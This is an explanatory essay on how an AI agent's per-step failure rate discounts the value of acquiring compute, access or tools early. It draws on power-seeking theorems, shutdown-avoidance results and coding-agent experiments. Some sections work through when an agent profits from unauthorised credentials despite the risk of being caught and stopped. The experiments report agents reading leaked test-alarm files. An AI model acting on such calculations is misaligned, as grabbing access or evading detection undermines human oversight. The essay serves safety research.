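# How the risk of failing partway affects an AI agent's incentive to acquire resources early

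## Long agent tasks, early investment and the argument from unreliability

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works through a task by taking many actions, such as reading files, running commands and checking the results. On a long task, an agent may do better by first acquiring something that will help later, such as computing power, access to an account, a software tool or money. AI safety researchers pay attention to this behaviour because an agent that collects more access than its task requires is harder to supervise, and because some of them expect very capable agents to collect a great deal. One line of reasoning suggests that unreliable agents have little incentive to acquire resources early. An agent that makes frequent mistakes will often fail before the thing it acquired becomes useful, wasting the effort of acquiring it. By the same reasoning, the incentive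 should grow as agents become more reliable, even if their goals stay the same.

### Runs, steps and final reward

A *run* is one attempt by an agent at a task. Many researchers call it a "trajectory" or "episode". *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long agent tasks, defines an episode as one complete attempt that ends in success, failure or a time-out. A *step* is one turn of the loop inside a run. The model receives a record of what has happened so far and produces an action, then the surrounding software, called a harness or scaffold, executes the action and adds the result to the record. Chen and colleagues report that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness.

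*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the research organisation METR's page of AI agent measurements, describes a typical set-up. METR launches six independent runs on every task, each lasting many steps, up to a limit on time and on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

A *final reward* is a reward that arrives only at the end of a run and depends only on whether the agent completed the task. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a method of training in which a model's behaviour shifts towards whatever earned a high score. A developer can instead score each step separately. Under a final reward, an agent that takes 95 good steps and then breaks the program gets the same zero as an agent that went wrong immediately. Chen and colleagues find that final rewards become less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers have responded by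 building step-by-step scores. An agent trained with a final reward earns nothing for acquiring something early in a run unless the run succeeds.

### Acquiring resources first

The expectation that agents will seek resources rests on the thesis of *instrumental convergence*, which holds that a few means, such as resources and continued operation, serve many different goals. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) predicted that almost all advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript of his conference presentation of that paper, Omohundro (2009) gave the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, and more time, energy and matter would help it play, as they would help with almost any other goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard wording in 2012. He argued that certain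 instrumental values raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives some formal support to the claim about resources, with the caution that treating money, energy or compute as useful for *any* goal is a considerable idealisation.

Much of this literature is about superintelligent systems and very large amounts of power, but the same logic applies on a smaller scale, within a single task. An *early investment* is an action early in a run that uses time or other resources to acquire something that becomes useful only later in the run.

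One example task in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) is to speed up a Python program that tests trading strategies on past data. The goal is to make the program thirty times faster by writing custom code for graphics processors, which takes a human expert about eight hours. Suppose an agent's run on a similar task lasts ten hours, and it spends the first hour obtaining more compute. It applies for a larger quota, sets up a second and a third machine and copies the project across. During that hour the program gets no faster. The extra machines become useful in about the sixth hour, when the agent has several candidate versions and can test them all at once. But if the agent misread the requirements in the third hour, the extra machines only speed up the testing of code that doesn't meet them.

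The agent in this example has done nothing improper so far. Safety researchers worry about the version in which it obtains the same machines with credentials that nobody authorised it to use. The term "early investment" covers both versions, because in both the agent gives something up first and benefits later. An agent that uses stolen credentials also risks someone noticing and stopping the run.

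An agent has an *incentive* to invest early when doing so raises the run's expected reward. Whether it has this incentive depends on the task and the odds. The agent doesn't have to want anything to have the incentive, and it may not act on it.

### How small error rates compound

An agent is more likely to fail on a longer run because each step is another chance to make a mistake. In the simplest model, the agent gets each step right with the same probability *p*, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the run. The probability of completing *n* steps is then *p*ⁿ. An agent that is 99 percent reliable at each step finishes a 100-step run about 37 percent of the time, while one that is 99.9 percent reliable finishes about 90 percent of the time.

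| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A small improvement in the reliability of each step, from 99 to 99.9 percent, thus lets the agent take about ten times as many steps with the same overall chance of success.

The same calculation applies to the extra compute. Suppose the ten-hour run has 100 steps, ten per hour, though an actual run might well have more. The agent has the machines by step 10 and starts to benefit from them at about step 60, so it has to get through 50 steps in between without a ruinous mistake. Its chance of doing so is about 61 percent if each step is 99 percent reliable, and 95 percent if each step is 99.9 percent reliable.

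The model is most realistic for tasks in which later work depends on earlier work. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel and a mistake in one would not affect the others. Its example of a long task is repeatedly debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what came before. The characteristic failures that Chen and colleagues describe occur in tasks of this kind: the agent loses track of an earlier decision, declares a half-finished job done, or drifts from its original goal.

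The assumption that any mistake is fatal is much less plausible, because agents can notice errors and undo them. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in what agents can do mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. So the 99 percent in the table is best read as the chance of avoiding an unrepaired error, which may be much higher than the chance of avoiding errors altogether.

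### What time horizons measure

The best-known measurements of agent reliability concern whole tasks, and there is no standard published figure for reliability per step. Kwa and colleagues, most of whom work at METR, assembled 170 tasks, mainly in software, that take people from one second to around 30 hours. They timed skilled humans on most of them, in more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours, and then ran AI agents on the same tasks. For each agent they fitted a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a human needs. The *50 percent time horizon* is the task length, in human expert time, at which the curve predicts a 50 percent chance of success. The *80 percent time horizon* is defined in the same way and is always shorter, because agents do better on tasks that people finish sooner. In the data of March 2025 it was roughly a fifth as long. The 50 percent horizon of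 the leading model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was about 50 minutes. Horizons have since grown so much that METR warns against relying on its measurements above 16 hours.

It is easy to read a two-hour time horizon as a statement that the agent can work for two hours before it breaks down. METR rejects this reading outright. The horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can manage, with human time as the yardstick, and the agent's own working time is a separate quantity. On tasks that they complete successfully, agents are typically several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go where a human would build it up bit by bit. An agent might therefore finish a two-hour task in half an hour. (To add to the confusion, Chen and colleagues use "horizon" for the number of sequential actions a task requires, which is different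 again.)

Acquiring the compute early, as in the example, is worthwhile only if the agent gets through the steps between obtaining it and using it. A time horizon doesn't give the number of those steps or the chance of failing at each one. Estimating them from a time horizon requires further assumptions about how human time translates into steps and where in a run failures happen.

At an agent's 50 percent horizon, its chance of success averages 50 percent across tasks but can be much higher or lower on a particular task. METR reports that an agent built on GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, this agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An early investment was close to safe on the tasks it always completed and close to worthless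 on those it always failed, although the average success rate would suggest the same risk for both.

### The argument and its sources

With these terms in place, the argument from unreliability runs as follows.

1. An early investment has its cost now and its benefit later in the run.
2. Each further step brings some chance of an error that ruins the run, and over many steps these chances compound.
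3. The agent may therefore fail before the benefit arrives, and then the benefit is lost.
4. So at the moment of choice the investment is worth less than it would be to an agent that was certain to get that far, and the reduction is larger for less reliable agents.
5. Therefore, as an agent becomes more reliable, the same early investment becomes worth more to it.

Suppose extra machines take an agent an hour of work to acquire and save an hour and a half once they come into use, in a run with a fixed time limit. With a 61 percent chance of getting that far, the agent saves about 54 minutes on average, less than the hour it spent. With a 95 percent chance, it saves about 86 minutes, so the investment becomes worthwhile even though the task, the machines and the goal are the same. This matters for safety because it implies that today's agents could show restraint partly because acquiring things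 is rarely worth the time. If so, that restraint would weaken as they improve.

No author appears to have published the argument in this form. Its parts come from separate literatures, and Joe Carlsmith comes closest to joining them, in an essay on the conditions under which an AI system would seek power in unintended ways. One condition is that the system cares about outcomes far enough in the future for it to get power and then use it. An agent that has to finish a coding task within ten minutes might have no time to hack into extra compute, even if the compute would help. Other conditions are that the agent carries out its plans coherently and that seeking power is the better choice overall, given the chance that the attempt fails.

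Carlsmith's framework covers most of this, but its chance of failure is the chance that the attempt to gain power fails, as when an employee is caught trying to steal from the company's payment system. The argument from unreliability adds the risk that the agent gets its compute without trouble and then fails at the ordinary work it wanted the compute for.

Formal work on power-seeking also addresses the effect of delay. In reinforcement learning, a *discount factor* between 0 and 1 sets how much value a reward loses for each step of delay. Near 0, only the next reward counts, and near 1, distant rewards count almost fully. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, conjecture that when the discount factor is close to 1, optimal agents tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of any other agents. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*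 (2022) suggests that heavy discounting may favour power that is useful soon, and light discounting power that is useful in the long run. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proves that among agents that can interfere with their own off switch, more patient agents will give up more to do so.

Replacing "patient" with "reliable" in Thornley's result gives something very much like the argument from unreliability. The substitution works because a steady chance of failing at each step lowers the value of later rewards just as a discount factor does. But some of Turner and colleagues' results hold at every discount factor. In environments with the right symmetries, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions, however heavily the agent discounts the future. A short effective future may therefore weaken the incentive to acquire resources without removing it.

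The first of two remaining questions is whether the inference is valid. The argument assumes that the risk of failure reduces the benefit of early investment, while the cost and the risk itself stay the same. That isn't true if, for instance, investing early makes failure less likely.

The other is whether agents respond to the incentive at all. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's wording conflates what would help an agent reach its goals with what agents will in fact pursue. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it. Likewise, an agent that is very likely to finish its task could leave the extra compute alone because it gives weight to other things or because its training discouraged such detours. An agent that is likely to fail could still go after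 the compute if neither its training nor its planning took the odds into account. The theorems of Turner and colleagues do not settle this, since they describe optimal behaviour, and Turner and colleagues note that even superhuman learned behaviour is rarely optimal in complex environments. An agent's failure rate can influence what it does only through training, where a detour followed by a failed run earns no reward, or through planning, where the agent would need a fair estimate of its own chances before starting the detour.

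## How a chance of failing works as a discount

Suppose an agent will receive a benefit worth *B* after *k* more steps if it makes no ruinous mistake along the way. It avoids such a mistake at each step with probability *p*. The *hazard*, 1 − *p*, is the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far. If the steps are independent, the chance of surviving all *k* of them, called the *survival probability*, is *p*ᵏ. The agent gets *B* with that probability and nothing otherwise, so the benefit is worth *p*ᵏ × *B* on average.

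An agent that never fails but is impatient, with a discount factor of γ, values a reward *k* steps away at γᵏ times its face value. If γ equals *p*, the failure-prone agent's chance of surviving each step, the two agents put the same value on every future reward. For example, an agent with no impatience but a 1 percent chance of failing at each step values a reward 50 steps away at about 61 percent of its face value, an *implicit discount* of about 39 percent. An agent that never fails but has a discount factor of 0.99 would value that reward equally.

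The match holds for whole plans too. If a plan brings some reward at every step for as long as the run lasts, the agent collects the reward at step *t* with probability *p*ᵗ. Its expected total is the sum of all the rewards, each multiplied by *p*ᵗ. Reinforcement learning algorithms usually maximise this kind of sum, with a discount factor in place of *p*. So a patient agent that can fail has the same best plan as an impatient agent that never fails, if the discount factor equals *p*. If an agent is both fallible and impatient, the two factors multiply, so a 0.99 chance of getting through each step and a discount factor of 0.99 give a combined factor of about 0.98.

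This equivalence holds only if the agent cares about average reward alone and the hazard is the same whatever the agent does. An agent that dislikes risk would prefer 61 percent of a reward for certain to a 61 percent chance of the whole. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) treats the basic equivalence as well known, crediting a textbook by Puterman, but drops the second condition. In its model, the chance that someone stops the agent depends on the accumulated costs of the agent's actions, so the discount factor changes with what the agent does.

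### The continuous version

Measuring the wait in time is sometimes easier than counting steps. Let λ be a constant hazard per unit of time. Over any very short interval, the survival probability falls by a fraction equal to λ times the interval's length, so the probability of surviving to time *t* is exp(−λ*t*). *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) gives the equivalent discount factor, γ = exp(−λ), which makes exp(−λ*t*) equal to γᵗ. The discount factor is 1 when the hazard is zero and falls towards 0 as the hazard grows without limit.

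A constant hazard also gives the agent a half-life, a term that Ord (2025) borrows from radioactive decay in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* The half-life is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by λ. At 99 percent reliability per step it is about 69 steps, and at 99.9 percent about 693. (Ord measures the length of tasks in human time rather than steps.) Because the hazard is constant, the agent's chance of surviving the next 50 steps is the same after 500 successful steps as it was at the beginning.

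*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) shows that if the hazard varies over the run, the probability of survival still acts as a discount, but the discount curve is no longer a simple exponential.

### Shapley's games and Yaari's savers

The equivalence between a chance of stopping and a discount is much older than AI agents. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced games in which two players repeatedly choose moves that determine a payment and the odds of which situation they face next. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* recounts that Shapley required play to end at some point with probability 1. If the chance of stopping is the same number *s* after every round, a payment *t* rounds away is worth (1 − *s*)ᵗ of its face value, and the expected total stays finite even though no round is certain to be the last. Attia and Oliu-Barton, in *A formula for the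 value of a stochastic game*, credit Shapley with proving that competitive games of this kind have a "discounted value". A constant chance of the game ending gives the same result as impatience, even if the players are not impatient.

Economists use the same reasoning for people who may die before they can spend their savings. The classic treatment is Yaari (1965), *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*. A later paper, *On Uncertain Lifetimes*, sets up a model in which survival probabilities are the only discount on future enjoyment, and links it to one of Yaari's cases.

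*On Uncertain Lifetimes* also describes a loan in which the borrower receives one dollar now and repays only if still alive when the next period starts. With a market interest rate of zero, the fair repayment is one dollar divided by the chance of survival. A borrower with an 80 percent chance of surviving owes $1.25, because the lender loses the whole dollar one time in five and has to recover it from the other four. An agent that invests early is in the lender's position, because it gives something up now and gets something back only if the run survives.

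### The required return

Let *C* be the cost of an early investment, fixed and paid at once, and let *S* be the probability that the run survives until the benefit *B* arrives. The expected benefit is *S* × *B*, so the investment is worth making when *S* × *B* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when *B*/*C* is greater than 1/*S*. The *required return* is the ratio of benefit to cost at which the investment breaks even, and with a fixed upfront cost it is 1/*S*.

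| Survival probability until the payoff | Required return | Approximate wait at 99% reliability per step | Approximate wait at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.05 | 5 steps | 51 steps |
| 80% | 1.25 | 22 steps | 223 steps |
| 67% | 1.5 | 40 steps | 405 steps |
| 50% | 2 | 69 steps | 693 steps |
| 25% | 4 | 138 steps | 1,386 steps |
| 10% | 10 | 229 steps | 2,301 steps |

An agent with a 50 percent chance of reaching the payoff should invest only if the payoff is more than double the investment. At 80 percent, the payoff needs to be just over 1.25 times the investment. The required return compounds with each step, so doubling the number of steps squares it, from 2 at 69 steps to 4 at 138.

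The extra machines in the earlier example took an hour to acquire and saved an hour and a half, a return of 1.5. They are worth acquiring only if the agent has at least a two-thirds chance of getting to use them. Since there are 50 steps between acquiring the machines and using them, the agent needs to be about 99.2 percent reliable at each step. An agent slightly more reliable than that should acquire the machines and one slightly less reliable should not, even though the machines are worth almost the same to both.

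The survival probability in the rule is the agent's chance of surviving from the investment to its payoff. Earlier risks don't count because the agent has already survived them when it decides whether to invest, and neither do later ones, since a failure after the payoff can't take the benefit back.

An agent that is 99 percent reliable at each step has only a 13 percent chance of finishing a 200-step run. But if at step 150 it considers a tool that will save effort by step 160, it has a 90 percent chance of getting there, so the tool needs to return only 1.11 times the effort invested. At step 10, a tool that becomes useful at step 190 needs to return about 6.1 times the effort. The same unreliable agent can have good reason to make short-term investments and very little reason to make long-term ones. Its overall success rate, which evaluations usually report, would be the wrong number to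 use for either decision.

Under a final reward, the payoff is the reward itself, and the relevant stretch runs to the end of the task. A tool that becomes useful at step 60 of a 100-step run then earns nothing if the agent fails at step 95. (In that situation the cost may not be fixed either, since time lost to the investment may matter only in runs that would otherwise have succeeded, and this changes the rule.)

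### What the power-seeking theorems say about the discount

If the chance of failing works as a discount factor, theorems about discounting should also apply to unreliable agents. The main ones come from Turner and colleagues, who work with Markov decision processes. In these models, an agent moves between states by choosing actions and receives a reward that depends on the state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy earns a higher total discounted reward.

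Turner and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the rewards. They measure the *power* of a state, roughly, by how well an optimal agent starting there would do on average over many randomly generated reward functions. In an early version of the paper, they proved that if the agent must pass through *k* steps without any choice before it reaches a powerful state, the power of its present position is a weighted average. The weight on the powerful state is the discount factor raised to *k*, and the rest is on the ordinary, uncontrolled reward the agent collects meanwhile. In a run with only a final reward, the agent collects nothing meanwhile, so the powerful state is worth *p*ᵏ of what it would be worth without the wait, which is the same implicit discount applied to options instead of a single benefit.

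Their results on what optimal agents do depend heavily on the discount rate. At a discount factor of 0, every optimal agent takes the best immediate reward, and no action is favoured across different goals. As the discount factor approaches 1, the results depend on how many places the agent could end up in. One small grid world has eleven states in which an agent can stay for ever, one of which represents shutdown. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, ten elevenths of reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, however complicated the steps needed to avoid it. For an agent with a substantial hazard, the complexity of those steps does matter, because each one is another chance to fail.

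The theorems that hold at every discount factor require what Turner and colleagues call "hard-to-satisfy environmental symmetries". The possible futures after one action must include a copy of everything the other action offers, with the same timing. A fork meets this condition if going right leads to three rooms and going left leads to two rooms just as far away. An early investment usually doesn't meet it, because the agent accepts a delay now in order to have more options later.

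Even a perfectly reliable agent will sometimes decline extra options. Turner and colleagues construct an environment where one move leads to a state with more power, but the other move is optimal for two thirds of reward functions because the powerful state is a detour on the way to the states they reward most. High reliability removes the implicit discount, but acquiring resources early still has to be useful for the task.

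### A choice among three outcomes

Turner and colleagues' results leave open what happens between the extremes when a wider choice takes longer to reach. In a small example of this case, an agent can take one outcome now or spend *k* risky steps to reach a choice among three others. The four outcomes have independent random values, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent knows these values, and failing on the way is worth 0.

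Each outcome's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the best of three is 3/4 on average. The agent compares the value of the outcome available now with *p*ᵏ times the best of the three. The chance that the immediate outcome's value is below a given number between 0 and 1 equals that number, so it has a 30 percent chance of being below 0.3, for instance. The chance that it is below *p*ᵏ times the best of the three is therefore *p*ᵏ × 3/4 on average. The wider choice is better for that share of value assignments, which is more than half only if *p*ᵏ exceeds 2/3.

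| Reliability per step | Longest wait at which most value assignments favour the wider choice | Share favouring the wider choice when it is 50 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 steps | 0.4% |
| 99% | 40 steps | 45% |
| 99.9% | 405 steps | 71% |
| 100% | no limit | 75% |

The threshold rises roughly tenfold each time the error rate falls tenfold, but some agents have an incentive to invest even beyond it. At 99 percent reliability and a distance of 50 steps, the wider choice is still better for 45 percent of value assignments, those where the immediate outcome is poor and one of the distant ones is good. Unreliability makes the investment less common among agents with different goals, without ruling it out for any particular agent.

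Adding more outcomes at the far end lowers the required survival probability, but it always stays above 50 percent. With *n* outcomes, the best of them averages *n*/(*n* + 1), and the required survival probability is (*n* + 1)/(2*n*). That is 75 percent for two outcomes, 67 percent for three and 55 percent for ten. At 99 percent reliability per step, no number of outcomes would lead a majority to wait more than 68 steps.

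These thresholds depend on the assumption that values are spread evenly. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, distinguishes "easy to please" agents, which find most outcomes almost as good as possible, from "hard to please" agents, which find most outcomes almost worthless. Suppose that each outcome in the example is worth either 1 or 0. If each has a nine in ten chance of being worth 1, 90 percent of value assignments favour taking the immediate outcome whenever the alternative carries any risk. If the chance is one in ten, about 24 percent favour the risky steps, 10 percent favour the immediate outcome and the rest are indifferent. These proportions are the same at any survival probability above zero, because an agent that values the immediate outcome at 0 loses nothing by taking the risk. An agent that can't complete its task without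 extra compute is in much the same position, so its unreliability gives it little reason not to seek that compute.

### Optimal policies and trained networks

This analysis assumes that the agent maximises its expected reward. The usual objection to the power-seeking theorems is that trained neural networks are not optimal policies, and that any goals they learn are not random draws from all possible reward functions. Developers choose the rewards, and a network may not learn to maximise them. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad sets out five challenges to such theorems and asks how far they bear on existential risk from AI.

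Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the requirement that an agent choose optimally. They consider a range of decision-making procedures, including random choice and choice based on learning, and find that many of them are *retargetable*, meaning that changing the goal given to the procedure can redirect its choices. They prove that retargetability is sufficient for a tendency to seek power. If there are many more ways to redirect a procedure towards keeping options open than towards closing them, most goals will lead it to keep them open.

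Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, build on this result to address the other part of the objection, the effect of training on goals. They assume that the agent learns a goal, represented as a reward function, for which its behaviour during training was optimal. Many goals usually meet this condition. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent learned to reach a coin that always lay at the end of the level. Both "get the coin" and "get to the end" fit its behaviour in training, and when researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ran past it to the end. The paper assumes that all the goals compatible with training are equally likely.

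They then place the agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on. Training doesn't determine the rewards of states the agent has never visited, so exchanging the rewards of two such states turns one compatible goal into another. Suppose shutting down is best under one goal, and the reward for shutdown is exchanged with the reward for a state to which the agent can keep returning. The agent can collect the shutdown reward only once but the other reward repeatedly, so carrying on becomes the better choice if the discounted number of visits is greater than 1. With *n* states that meet this condition, avoiding shutdown is better under at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals, which is at least 91 percent for ten states. With a higher discount factor, more states meet the condition and the proportion rises.

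Reading the discount factor as a survival probability shows how unreliable the agent can be while this argument still holds. Suppose the agent can stay in such a state once it reaches it. At 90 percent reliability per step, the state qualifies if it is at most 22 steps away, at 99 percent if it is at most 459 steps away, and at 99.9 percent if it is at most 6,905 steps away. These distances far exceed those in the three-outcome example because a reward that arrives at every step can make up for a low chance of getting there. The proof does not cover an agent whose learned goal is to finish one task and collect one final reward, because the discounted number of visits for a reward that arrives once is never more than 1. It would cover an agent that learned from the same training to hold on to something indefinitely.

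Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and ask for work that relaxes them. Two are demanding. The first is that, from the new situation, the agent can't reach anything it saw in training, which is rarely true of an agent that does one coding task after another. The second is that the agent still acts optimally for whatever goal it has learned. The proof therefore replaces the assumption about random goals with a more realistic one but keeps most of the assumption about competence.

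Tarsney's reply uses a model without rewards, training or discounting. Its agent cares only about final outcomes, which more closely matches a task with a final reward. An agent in this model has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over those outcomes. The model includes risk explicitly, by letting the agent either settle for a weaker position or accept some chance of a bad outcome to reach a stronger one. If the stronger position improves the agent's prospects whatever it wants, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will take the gamble once the risk is small enough. If the stronger position only adds options, some agents will not accept any risk, because the weaker position already offers what they want.

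How small the risk has to be depends on what the agent values. Tarsney leaves that calculation to future work, suggesting independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1 as one possible starting point. The three-outcome example is a very simple calculation of this kind. Tarsney also shows that, without more information about goals, no measure of power can rank positions so that an agent is always more likely to choose the higher-ranked of any two. The predictions are stronger when an agent has a realistic prospect of almost complete control over outcomes, which is far more power than a larger compute quota would give it.

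This only partly answers the objection about trained networks. Tarsney still assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, though he acknowledges that this is a substantive assumption and is sceptical of the common argument that optimisation will produce such agents. He also doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems are anything like random.

A discount factor is part of how an agent evaluates the future, and a hazard is how often the agent actually fails. An optimal policy accounts for both in the same way, but a trained agent may fail at 1 percent of its steps and behave as if it failed at 0.1 percent. In the three-outcome example, it would then accept waits of up to 405 steps, when its actual failure rate justifies waits of only up to 40.

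## When unreliability leaves early investment unchanged or favours it

The rule that an early investment must return at least 1/*S* assumes that the agent gives up the full amount invested even if the run later fails. Many investments instead expose the agent to added risk. An agent that spends ten extra steps setting up a tool has more chances to fail, but this matters little if it would probably have failed anyway. Some investments also change the chance of failure, or stay useful after the run has failed.

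We can compare these situations using a single 100-step task that gives a final reward of 1 if completed. Of the two agents from the earlier examples, the one that is 99 percent reliable at each step completes the task with probability 0.366, and the one that is 99.9 percent reliable completes it with probability 0.905.

### Case 1: a fixed cost

Suppose an investment at the start lowers the agent's total reward by 0.3 whether or not it completes the task, and adds 0.5 if it does. For the less reliable agent, the expected benefit is 0.366 × 0.5, or about 0.18, so investing loses it 0.12 on average. For the more reliable agent, the expected benefit is 0.45, so investing gains it 0.15, and the argument from unreliability fully holds in this case. The investment breaks even at a survival probability of 0.6, which on this task means about 99.5 percent reliability per step.

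But when the reward depends only on the final result, a failed run scores zero whatever the agent did along the way. Investing carries a fixed penalty only if the score also includes a deduction that applies to failed runs, such as one for computing time or for requesting access. If the developer subtracts the 0.3 only from successful runs, the agent chooses between a reward of 1 and a reward of 1.2 with the same chance of getting either, so it should invest at any level of reliability.

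### Case 2: a cost in extra steps

Under a final reward, an early investment usually requires extra steps, each with its own chance of error. Suppose an agent takes 10 steps to set up a tool that later saves 20, shortening the run from 100 steps to 90. The chance of completing the run rises from 0.366 to 0.405 for the less reliable agent and from 0.905 to 0.914 for the more reliable one. Both should invest, and the less reliable agent gains about four times as much.

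In general, an investment that takes *a* steps and saves *b* changes the chance of success from *p*¹⁰⁰ to *p*¹⁰⁰⁺ᵃ⁻ᵇ. For any *p* between 0 and 1, this is an improvement exactly when *b* is greater than *a*, so the agent's reliability doesn't affect whether it should invest.

An unreliable agent will still often fail before it uses the tool, but under a final reward the steps it wasted in a failed run don't reduce its reward. The investment affects the reward only when the extra steps cause a failure that would not otherwise have happened or the saved steps prevent one.

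This changes whether the agent should get the extra machines in the earlier example, which take ten steps to acquire and save fifteen. They were not worth getting at 99 percent reliability per step when the hour spent acquiring them was counted as a fixed loss of time. If only finishing the task matters, the agent should get them, because they shorten the run from 100 steps to 95 and raise its chance of success from 36.6 to 38.5 percent.

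Real steps differ in risk, but when the hazards are small, the risk of failing during a series of steps is roughly the sum of their hazards (the exact version sums −ln *p*, where *p* is each step's chance of success). Acquiring a tool is worthwhile if the steps needed to acquire it carry less total hazard than the steps it saves. If setting up the tool takes ten steps and saves twenty, a 1 percent hazard per step gives totals of 10 and 20 percent. If every hazard falls tenfold, the totals become 1 and 2 percent, and the investment is still worthwhile.

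If an agent's reliability improves more at one kind of work than another, its decision about whether to invest early can change in either direction. Suppose the agent fails at 2 percent of steps when requesting quotas and configuring machines, which is unfamiliar work, and at 1 percent of steps in ordinary coding. Ten steps of acquisition then carry about the same risk of failure as the twenty steps of coding they save, so the agent is close to indifferent. A new model that makes half as many errors in coding but no fewer in acquisition should not invest, whereas one that improves only at acquisition should. When the drawback of investing is the extra steps, better reliability therefore favours it only if agents improve faster at acquisition than at the work itself.

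#### The risk of being stopped

Suppose a completed task earns a reward of 1, or 1.5 if the agent has taken extra access without permission. Let *q* be the risk that someone notices the agent taking this access and stops the run, and suppose that taking it has no other downside. An agent that otherwise survives to complete the task with probability *S* expects a reward of *S* without the access and (1 − *q*) × *S* × 1.5 with it. Both rewards are proportional to *S*, so *S* doesn't affect which is larger. Reliable and unreliable agents both do better with the access if *q* is below one third and worse if it is above. The unreliable agent gains less from the access, but it also has proportionally less to lose from being stopped.

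If the access saves steps instead of adding to the reward, the less reliable agent has reason to accept a higher risk of being stopped. For a net saving of ten steps, an agent with a 99 percent chance of completing each step breaks even at a 9.6 percent risk, while an agent with a 99.9 percent chance breaks even at 1 percent.

The original argument applies again when getting caught brings a penalty beyond the lost run, because such penalties deter unreliable agents first. Suppose an agent that takes the access has a 20 percent chance of getting caught, which lowers its payoff by 0.5 on top of the lost run. The expected penalty is 0.1 for both agents. Before the penalty, the access is worth about 0.07 to the less reliable agent and 0.18 to the more reliable one, so only the more reliable agent still gains by taking it.

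### Case 3: an investment that reduces errors

Much of what an agent might acquire early would make later mistakes less likely. Examples are a machine for rehearsing risky changes, a set of backups, or credentials for a system where it can check its results. Suppose an agent takes ten steps at its ordinary error rate to acquire something that halves the error rate in the next 100 steps. Its chance of success becomes *p*¹⁰ × ((1 + *p*)/2)¹⁰⁰. For the agent at 99 percent per step, this chance rises from 0.366 to 0.548, a gain of 0.18. For the agent at 99.9 percent, it rises from 0.905 to 0.942, a gain of only 0.04, because that agent had few failures to prevent.

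If investing also subtracts a fixed 0.1 from the payoff, the less reliable of these two agents should invest and the more reliable one should not, which reverses the argument from unreliability. This doesn't extend to very unreliable agents. At 95 percent reliability per step, the same tool raises the chance of success from 0.6 percent to just 4.8 percent, because even half of a high error rate ruins almost every run. With the 0.1 deduction, investing is worthwhile between about 96.7 and 99.7 percent reliability per step, so an agent that improves steadily would first gain the incentive and later lose it.

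The calculation assumes that the tool helps both agents equally, but experiments suggest that agents differ a great deal in how much they benefit from help. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 requests, each building on code the agent wrote for earlier ones. In one version, an outside check notified the agent when verification failed and allowed one repair before the next request. This raised the share of completed chains by between 1 and 22 percentage points, with no clear relation to the agent's initial reliability. Claude Opus 5.5, the most reliable model, went from 67 to 74 percent, and Claude Opus 4.8, the least reliable, from 38 to 45. GPT-5.6 and GLM-5.3 both started at about 46 percent, but GPT-5.6 ended at 47 and GLM-5.3 at 69. None of the agents had to do anything to obtain the check, so these figures show the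 benefit of such an investment but not the effort it would require.

When the message named the failing tests, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5 percent of its mistakes in one round, compared with 16.8 percent after the bare message. An agent in this position would benefit from access to the hidden tests, which its developers would not want it to have. In the first run of a related experiment, Cuadron and Gupta sent some deliberate false alarms and accidentally left the schedule of alarms in files the agents could read. GPT-5.6 read at least one of these files in 13 to 19 of every 100 attempts. Reading a file takes very little effort, so this is weak evidence about investments that take more.

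The agents' own checks helped much less. The agents ran tests before 97 percent of their submissions, but 8.3 percent of submissions that followed a passing test run failed the hidden tests, compared with 8.6 percent of all submissions. The agents were testing what they had written, which was sometimes not what the request asked for. Spending ten steps on such tests would reduce the error rate by far less than half.

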